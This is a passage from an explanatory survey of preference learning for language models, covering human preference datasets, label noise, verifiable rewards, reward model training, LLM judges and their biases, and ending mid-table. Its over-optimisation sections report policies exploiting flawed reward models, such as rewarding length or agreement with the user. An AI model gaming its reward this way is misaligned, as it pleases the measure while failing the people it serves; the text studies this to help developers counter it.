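The usual Bradley–Terry fit doesn't account for how strongly raters prefer a response, even when they report it. Jiang and colleagues describe a remedy, which Meta used for Llama 2's chat models. It subtracts a margin m from the difference in rewards before applying the sigmoid, with a larger m for stronger preferences. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, the model normally gives the choice a probability of 0.73. With m = 1 it gives only 0.5, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart.

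A tie is useful information because it means that the two responses should have about equal rewards. Few human datasets accept ties, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests that this is because indifference seems to convey nothing useful. A rater who has no preference but must choose may do so at random or by something trivial such as length, and the dataset then records a preference the rater didn't have.

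A user can give a response a thumbs-up without comparing it with another, so a company can collect this feedback from millions of users. However, a generous user may approve of a response that a strict user would reject.

Edits give the developer the most information, but they take the most work. Suppose a rater corrects a model's summary by changing the day of a flight from Thursday to Tuesday. The original and edited summaries form a preference pair that differs in one word, which pinpoints the error. But the rater has to be able to fix the response, not just recognise a better one.

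Developers can also ask people to judge one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. Some of that disagreement was probably over how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

### Four human preference datasets

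*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used datasets. Crowdworkers talked with a language model, which offered two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so a developer who wants a harmless model has to reverse those choices. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

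They collected the data in three batches. Responses in the first batch came from their initial models. For the second, they used an early reward model to select among several responses, and for the third, they used models that they retrained about once a week on new choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. Only one annotator judged each prompt, so the dataset can't show where people disagree.

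The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is larger, with 385,000 preferences, but nobody gave them as training labels. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), each item consists of a post from one of 18 Reddit forums and two comments by Reddit users. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other and still has a higher score. The timing rule is sensible because an earlier comment has longer to collect votes and might win for that reason alone. *VPO* (2024) also uses the size of the two scores to estimate how strongly people prefer one comment, which a single choice between two responses can't show.

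SHP cost nothing to label, but it seems poorly suited to training an assistant. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared models trained on different human datasets. In every model family, training on SHP made the model worse. HH-RLHF did better, and a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, improved results steadily as the budget grew. Restricting SHP to certain topics or filtering it by score didn't close the gap, which the paper takes as a sign that the problem lies in the preferences themselves. That is plausible, since people upvote jokes and stories as well as useful answers. But Reddit users wrote all the responses, even those left after filtering, so the style of the comments could also be the cause. Having paid annotators relabel the same comments would help separate the two explanations.

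Each label in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took much more work. Nvidia collected 40,476 items, using prompts from real conversations and responses from 17 models. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-point scale, and each wrote a short reason. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those judging science or programming needed a relevant degree or work experience. They could search the web but not use a language model.

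Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which indicates excellent agreement among the judgements they kept. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three judgements on each pair that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. If three of five raters call the first response better and the other two call the second much better, this process keeps the three matching judgements and records perfect agreement, although 40% of the raters disagreed. Discarding the other two judgements is reasonable if those raters were careless, but if they had different tastes, it removes the evidence a developer would need to notice the difference.

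Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, keeps some of that evidence. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators picked the best of four responses and explained 44% of their choices in writing. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. A choice that took two minutes would therefore cost about $0.93 to $3, and having several people judge each prompt multiplies that cost.

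Zhang and colleagues also found that the choice of responses limits what can be learned from labels. They surveyed 15,000 people and found wide differences in the values they liked to see in a response, such as religious or secular ones. The 21 language models tested varied much less. When a model wrote four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. If none does, people who would have preferred such a response cannot show it. Asking one model to write four responses together, with instructions to represent diverse values, raised the figure to 60%, and the researchers used this method to build their dataset.

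### Length and other shortcuts

Longer responses tend to be preferred in several of these datasets. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that length predicts the preferred response better in SHP than in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, though it doesn't fully explain the preferences in either.

Careful labelling doesn't remove the bias towards longer responses. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference and tested it on pairs of a good response and a flawed one. When both were short, it gave the good one the higher reward 84.6% of the time. When the flawed one was longer, this fell to 59.8%. For a reward model trained on the multilingual part, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A different company managed the annotators for that part, and the prompts were different too, so it is unclear what caused the smaller drop.

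Labels can encourage a shortcut even when all of them are correct. If longer responses are better in most pairs, a model may learn to reward length itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about agreement with the user. When most users' claims are valid, raters correctly prefer responses that accept them, but a model may still learn that agreement earns reward.

### Agreement and flipped labels

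Human raters choosing between two responses usually agree between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied their training data and 77.3% in a separate group. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among people on 300 samples. These figures aren't directly comparable, since people agree more often when one response is clearly worse. The selection of raters can also raise agreement, and OpenAI chose its raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

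Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two raters then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that e is about 16%. But we would see the same rate if nobody made mistakes and 16% of people preferred the other response.

Some disagreement is clearly not error. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers collected many ratings of the same responses to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the ratings were spread almost evenly from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should treat such variation as information and publish each annotator's labels instead of an average.

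Where disagreement does come from mistakes, its effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the true probability that people prefer the first response, and suppose that a fraction e of labels are the wrong way round at random. The share of recorded labels in favour of the first response is then

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If p is 90% and e is 20%, the recorded share is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 74% more precise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in rewards falls from about 2.20 to 1.05. The better response still gets the higher reward, as it does whenever e is below 50%, but the policy moves less towards it because the KL-penalised objective depends on the size of the difference.

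A developer who knows the error rate e can recover the share that error-free labels would give, since (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.9. But this correction magnifies random variation in the sample, so matching the precision of error-free labels requires about six times as many labels.

Biased mistakes are worse than random ones because they can reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter response, but a fifth of the labels go to the longer one whatever its quality. The shorter response then gets only 48% of the labels (0.8 × 60%), so it ranks below the longer one. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not correct this.

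### Matching answers, running tests and checking proofs

For some tasks, a program can judge the responses, which avoids fatigue and flattery and costs very little per response. In maths, it compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The comparison is harder because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a toolkit that recognises such equivalents.

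They also removed problems for which the rule would work badly: proofs, which have no final answer to match; multiple-choice questions, which encourage the model to guess without useful reasoning; and machine-written problems, which may come with wrong reference answers. Even on the remaining 261,440 problems, a model could pass by reaching the right number through bad reasoning.

For programming, the rule runs a set of unit tests, each checking the program's result for a particular input. Gao and colleagues describe methods that convert the test results into several score levels. For example, a program that runs but fails a test can score higher than one that doesn't run. A program that passes every test may still be wrong on other inputs, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

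Proof checkers are the strictest of these rules. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, the computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement captures the intended question, so a model can give a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Whether a correct answer is a preference

Gao and colleagues include these rules in preference learning. They would argue that someone who asks for 17 × 6 prefers 102 to any other answer, and that a rule only saves a rater from having to check the answer. A rater who knew the right answer would presumably choose it.

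The opposing view is that correctness doesn't depend on what anyone chooses. If every rater preferred 92, the answer would still be 102. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore distinguish training on human preferences from training on verifiable rewards, their term for rewards from checks like these.

Preferences can also differ from correctness in practice. Wang and colleagues asked their programming annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those labels picked the right program 54.8% of the time on a benchmark where only correctness mattered and guessing would score 50%. Software engineers do care whether they can read a program, so the labels weren't necessarily bad.

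*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes a position in between, treating checkable qualities as one component of a preference. This seems the best view. A correctness check is feedback because it shows which responses are better in one respect, and it is often good evidence of what people want. But it can't distinguish between two correct answers, one clear and one baffling, that people would judge very differently. Training on such a rule could therefore make a model more accurate while people came to like its responses less, and that would not meet the survey's definition of preference learning.

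### From verdicts to pairs and rewards

Rule-based verdicts work in the same algorithms as human labels. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with DPO by having it write several answers to each problem, then pairing a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For GRPO, they gave correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, then subtracted the average reward across the answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25.

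If all eight answers are correct (average 1) or all eight are wrong (average 0), each answer's score equals the average, so every answer gets zero. DPO has no pair to learn from either, because it needs both a correct and a wrong answer. The model therefore learns nothing from a prompt that is too easy or too hard for it.

A model's attempts at a problem often all get the same verdict. With eight attempts, the chance of this is less than 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, 66% if it solves it 95% of the time, and 92% if it solves it only 1% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their maths samples when they trained on maths and everyday requests together. As a model improves, more of its problems become too easy, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones.

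The limitation applies to methods that compare responses to the same prompt. RFT would still train the model to imitate eight correct answers, and PPO could get a training signal from them if its critic had predicted that some would fail.

### Verifiable rewards alongside human labels

According to Lanchantin and colleagues, maths problems with reference answers had become a standard way to train models by 2025. They trained one model on both maths problems and everyday requests, using a rule to score the maths and a reward model to score the everyday responses. This gave better results on average than training on either kind of task alone, and better everyday responses than training only on everyday requests.

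In 2026, developers still need human preference data alongside verifiable rewards. No fixed rule can determine which of two stories is more engaging, so researchers are still comparing which human datasets are worth paying for, as in *Human or Synthetic?*. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models. It is hard to tell how much these companies rely on each source. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis showing that the developers of major models had almost stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

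## Feedback from trained reward models

During reinforcement learning, a policy generates far more responses than people could judge, so a reward model scores them instead. Developers train the reward model on choices people have already made, and it can then score any new response almost instantly. This provides new rewards throughout training, even if people made those choices months earlier.

### From a language model to a reward

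A reward model begins as a language model, often the same SFT model that becomes the policy. Developers replace its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. The model takes a prompt followed by a response as input, and its output at the final token is the reward. The new layer starts with arbitrary values, so the rewards are meaningless at first.

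For each preference pair, the program scores the two responses separately and computes

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this value.

| Chosen reward minus rejected | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
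| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted chance. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the most influence.

For a single choice, a wider gap always means a lower loss, but when raters disagree, the average loss is lowest at a particular gap. If 73% pick the first response, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.66 at a gap of 2. Most datasets label each pair only once, however, so a model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise the choices and become overconfident. To avoid this, developers have usually made a single pass through the data. That limit may be too strict, since *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight of their eighteen best reward models had made two passes.

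A reward model's accuracy also depends on the language model it is built on. In the same experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was good at maths judged maths better than Llama-based reward models ten times larger.

### Classifiers, pairwise models and grades for each step

If a rule can mark responses right or wrong, developers can use its labels to train a binary classifier on single responses. The loss is −[ c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p) ], where c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the predicted probability that the response is correct. This probability is meaningful by itself, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward is meaningful only in comparison with another response's reward. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, a good classifier gives them all low scores, while a Bradley–Terry model only ranks them. The classifier can also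 score answers to users' questions, which the rule can't check because they don't come with reference answers.

A pairwise scoring model reads both responses together. In their survey, Gao and colleagues argue that this is easier than scoring each response alone, so a smaller model can do it. Their example is PairRanker, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and whose rankings had the highest correlation with ChatGPT's. This correlation measures agreement with another language model, not with people.

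The disadvantage of a pairwise model is that it gives no global score. It may predict that A beats B 70% of the time, but PPO needs a single number for A. Swamy and colleagues use the share of other responses that A beats as its reward, but that share depends on which responses A is compared with.

A process reward model grades each step of a response. Suppose a policy calculates 17 × 6 by writing 10 × 6 = 60, then 7 × 6 = 48, then 60 + 48 = 108. A model that grades only the outcome gives the whole response a low reward. A process reward model should give the first step a high grade and the second a low one, which gives the algorithm the location of the mistake. The third step is harder to grade because the addition is correct but uses the wrong result from the second step.

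Labelling the steps of a solution by hand takes a long time. Gao and colleagues describe search methods that label steps automatically by finishing the solution many times from each one. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer after the first step and none do after the second, the second step is probably wrong. The labels are less reliable when the model can correct earlier mistakes, because attempts that continue from a wrong step can still reach the right answer.

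Some newer reward models write an assessment in words before giving a verdict, which makes them similar to language models used as judges.

### Measuring over-optimisation

A policy trained for long enough will produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Over-optimisation begins when more training raises the measured reward but lowers true quality. Using human judgements to trace true quality over the course of training would be expensive, since every point on the curve needs many of them.

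In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao (not the Gao of the survey), Schulman and Hilton (2022), of OpenAI, replaced human labellers with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the policy's scores from both that model and the gold model.

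They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n (about 5.9 at n = 1,000), so they could plot both methods on the same scale.

In both cases, the true reward rose and then fell while the measured reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the change in true reward:

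best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors overtake the gains. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses, and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

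One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored a sponge highest among ten responses, a tornado highest among a hundred, and a pothole highest among 30,000. The small model scored the tornado far above the sponge, but the gold model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. The gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, so its scores are imperfect too.

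### What made it better or worse

Larger reward models did better. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same across reward model sizes, while β shrank steadily as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore mostly delayed the decline and made it gentler.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686 on new pairs, against 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Four passes through the same data gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Human labels contain mistakes that the gold model's labels did not, so the threshold is probably higher for human data.

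The size of the policy had surprisingly little effect on the KL divergence at which true reward peaked. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same point.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given KL divergence the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping training earlier had the same effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far the policy can go wrong but does not make the reward model safer to optimise against.

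Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is right for one method can be wrong for another.

### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Random error in the reward can explain why true reward rises more slowly than measured reward. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected true gain is then the measured gain multiplied by

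Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. Choosing a higher-scoring response still helps, so this kind of noise can't make true reward fall.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length may keep doing so when extra length no longer helps. They had seen trained policies give very long answers when short ones would have been better.

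Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses should therefore help. Anthropic did this, retraining its models roughly weekly. Under the reinforcement learning formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the true reward. With β = 0.2 and d = 2.5, four rounds would add about 0.7. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

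The experiment doesn't measure the effect of human raters' mistakes, such as approving a faulty program, because it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition. The gold model and the smaller ones were also all GPT-3 models and may make the same mistakes, in which case the study understates the problem.

### Later work on data and ensembles

The models in the 2022 study are now outdated, but later work found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar algorithms, which have no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

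Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and q the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, then

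gain ≤ s × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2qM) ) )

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws is only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. When M is large, doubling the data lets a developer safely move the policy only a little further, because it raises the useful KL divergence by log 2, or about 0.7.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward that best-of-n could reach grew in line with √log M. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for a straight line. The steep fall in returns is therefore more certain than the exact formula. As in 2022, a model stood in for people, and nobody has yet checked the formula by training a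 policy.

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. If three models score a strange response 3, 3 and −1, taking the lowest score protects against the first two models' errors. The survey lists several variations, including one that averages the models' parameters so that only one model has to run. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, but the title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and others, says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it. We should expect this because models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if all three models have learned to reward length, the lowest score will still favour longer responses.

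### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test items on which the best response gets the highest reward. The benchmark RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished prompts from real users. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25% on those. The "focus" items test whether a model can spot answers that miss the point of the request. The "ties" items have several right answers, as when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a model loses marks if its rewards for the right answers differ more from one another than from its rewards for the wrong ones.

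These are some of the leading scores that Malik and colleagues report. The last three rows are language models acting as judges, and newer versions have since replaced the two from Google and Anthropic:

| Model | Average | Focus | Safety | Ties | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.1 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
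| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 82.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model has the highest average score but is 12 points behind Gemini in maths. Even the best model often fails to detect that a response has broken an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u".

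The scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and the correlation between the models' average scores and their average best-of-16 results was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship for code and maths with its own test. This isn't surprising, because picking the best of four responses is nearly the same task as picking the best of 16.

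Results after reinforcement learning are much harder to predict. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter policy. Very low benchmark scores were associated with worse policies, but suitable reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO.

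Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

### Accuracy and variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest why accuracy predicts so little in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while the speed of learning also depends on how far apart they are. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same reward, the algorithm is slow to make any of them more likely. They measure the spread by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of a response's reward from the policy's average reward.

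For example, suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are again 0, 1 and 2, but the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01. One reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 2. It ranks every pair correctly, but it barely separates the two common responses, so its variance is only 0.04. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1. It ranks one of the three pairs wrong, but its variance is 0.95. If the policy's only parameters are its three scores, the true average reward at first rises about 18 times as fast with the less accurate model. However, training with that model eventually leads the policy to B, while training with the accurate one leads it to C.

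Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. If the variance falls a thousandfold, the guaranteed minimum time becomes ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy, because different policies produce different responses. These last two proofs cover only policies that store a separate score for every response. The dependence on the policy may help explain why reward models in Malik and colleagues' tests worked badly with unrelated policies, though that experiment didn't isolate variance as the cause.

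They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with different reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses stored in UltraFeedback. A sixth ranked everything perfectly but squeezed the scores together. These are the figures for three of the mixtures, the sixth model and the true reward itself, with all rewards on a common scale:

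| Source of the reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on stored responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly but scored them close together improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the less accurate models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

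After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28, but this figure comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but make training slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. A combined measure of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a second experiment, a weak public reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but the true reward didn't rise to match.

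A reward model therefore still needs to be accurate, specifically on the responses that the policy writes. Among the models trained on mixtures, the one trained only on stored responses had the highest accuracy on stored responses and the lowest on the policy's own. A benchmark made of stored responses would have ranked it first, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

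## Language models as judges

A reward model learns what people prefer from thousands of comparisons. A developer can instead give a large language model a prompt and two responses and ask which is better, without training it on comparisons first. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. Gao and colleagues describe it as more direct than training a reward model and easier to adjust. To favor shorter responses, for example, a developer can add a sentence to the judge's instructions, whereas a reward model would need new labels.

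### Comparing, grading and checking

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two responses, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one response a score from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a reference answer.

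Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but it needs far more verdicts when there are many responses. Grading each response on its own needs fewer verdicts, though the grades may shift if the developer switches to another judge.

A judge can also grade by rubric, which is a list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have the judge decide whether a response meets each criterion, and compute the reward as

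r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The rubric might have four criteria: the response warns about bleeding (essential), advises asking a pharmacist (important), names another painkiller (optional) and doesn't suggest stopping warfarin (pitfall). A response that gives the warning and avoids the pitfall but meets neither of the other criteria gets 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. A response that omits the warning but meets the other three criteria also gets 0.66, although it hasn't answered the question.

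Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle. As an alternative, they show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better in their experiments, but it hides how the judge weighed the criteria.

### From a prompt to a training label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of summaries. Their prompt explained the task, sometimes gave worked examples, presented a post with two summaries, and ended with "Preferred Response=". They then took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to 1, so 0.56 and 0.24 would become 0.7 and 0.3. When they first asked the model for an explanation and added it to the prompt, its verdicts were consistently closer to people's.

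Judges often favour a response because of its position, so the program repeats the comparison with the summaries swapped. Suppose the judge chooses summary A in 70% of trials when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. The average is 55%, and the 30-point difference is the effect of order. A developer who used only one order would conclude that A was clearly better or that it was worse, depending on the order.

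The 55% becomes a soft label for training a reward model. If d is A's reward minus B's, the loss is

loss = −[ 0.55 log σ(d) + 0.45 log σ(−d) ]

This is lowest when d is about 0.20, so the reward model learns only a slight preference for A.

Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a response wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. If the verdicts in the example are independent, A wins 28% of the time, B wins 18% and they tie 54%.

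Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. Their judge reads one response and assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the response's final score is the average weighted by those probabilities. If the judge gives 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the final score is 7.1. This average can separate two responses that would both get a 7 if the judge gave a single number. Training this way also avoids the problem of a reward model going out of date as the policy changes, but the judge, which is usually much larger than a reward model, has to score every response during training.

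### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on responses from six models. GPT-4 and a person chose the same response 85% of the time, while two people did so 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If labels are evenly split between two options, random verdicts agree half the time, so 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

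The 85% also leaves out ties and cases where GPT-4 gave a different verdict when the order of the answers changed, which together made up about 36% of the comparisons. When these are included as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another without having better judgment. If each person departs from the majority view on about 11% of pairs of responses, two people agree on 81% of pairs, but a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with a random person on 89%. When people had disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation, and these people were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. The explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

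Agreement also rose from 70% when the two models were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. The lower figure seems more relevant to preference learning, which often compares two responses from the same model.

More recent studies test newer judges, mostly on specific criteria rather than on which response people prefer. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) and *NormasTCU* (2026) also report how well people agreed with one another.

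| Study | What the judge decided | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, people with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response broke a given rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What a model did with its claim after a user disagreed | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *NormasTCU* | How relevant a document was to a search | Mostly 0.41–0.60 | 0.55–0.73 |

In the second row, the judge seems to do about as well as a person on a hard task, but similar kappas can come from different mistakes. People can disagree over borderline cases while the judge gets clear ones wrong. When both people put a response in the same one of four categories, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the categories to two.

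*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and rated 27 as agreeing with people at least about as well as people agreed with one another. The average kappa between people was 0.80. Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5, so the test may be too easy to separate strong judges. A good average can also depend on familiar material. In the healthcare review, the median kappa over ten studies was 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them.

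### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues measured how easily an answer's position or length could mislead three early judges. To test position, they used pairs of similar answers from the same model. To test length, they took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its items.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
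|---|---|---|---|
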